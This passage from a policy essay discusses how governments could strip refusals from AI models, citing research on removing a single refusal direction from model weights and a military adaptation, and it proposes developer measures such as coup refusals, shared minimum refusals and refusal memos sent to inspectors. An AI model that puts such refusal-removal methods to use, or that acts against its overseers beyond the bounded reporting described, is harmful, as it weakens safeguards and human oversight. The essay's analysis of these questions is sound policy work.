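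The state could also keep the model and remove its refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity, which an engineer can delete. EdgeRunner used a similar technique on a military model. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2%. Both studies needed direct access to the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. A government can download an open model's weights, but it would need the company's help, a court order or theft to get a closed model's weights. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests how an executive might try to compel that help.

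Claude's constitution tells it not to resist retraining, so it would not prevent a change that removed its objections to unlawful orders. If it had strong evidence that someone had stolen its weights or was training it without authority, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but successful retraining would remove that disposition too. The remaining protection comes from the people involved, since someone has to order the change and a few engineers have to carry it out, test the result and keep quiet about it. Those engineers are better placed than most officials to recognize misuse, because the purpose of removing such objections is hard to mistake.

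### What developers could do

Forethought recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, including coups by heads of state or the developers' own executives, and let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties. Anthropic has adopted the refusal rule on paper for its general models. It and its competitors could extend the rule to government versions and publish any exceptions. It is easy to justify an exception for handling classified documents but not one for helping to overturn an election.

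Developers could also agree on a minimum set of acts that all their models would refuse to carry out, because one company's refusal achieves little while its competitors comply. The set would have to be narrow to survive commercial pressure and the D.C. Circuit's ruling. It could sensibly start with acts that are already crimes for soldiers, since an "any lawful use" clause does not cover them. A company that trained its model to refuse only those acts could truthfully say that it was holding the government to the terms of their contract.

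Finally, developers could have models report refusals to someone other than the operator. Shulkitas proposed that a worried officer send a signed memo to the commander with a copy to an inspector general. If the contract provided for it, a model could automatically send a similar memo whenever it refused an order on legal grounds. The commander could still overrule the model or use a different one, but the inspector would have a dated record of what the commander had asked for. The executive would have to agree to this contract term and could later dismiss the inspector, so Congress would do better to require the memos by law and have copies sent to its own committees.
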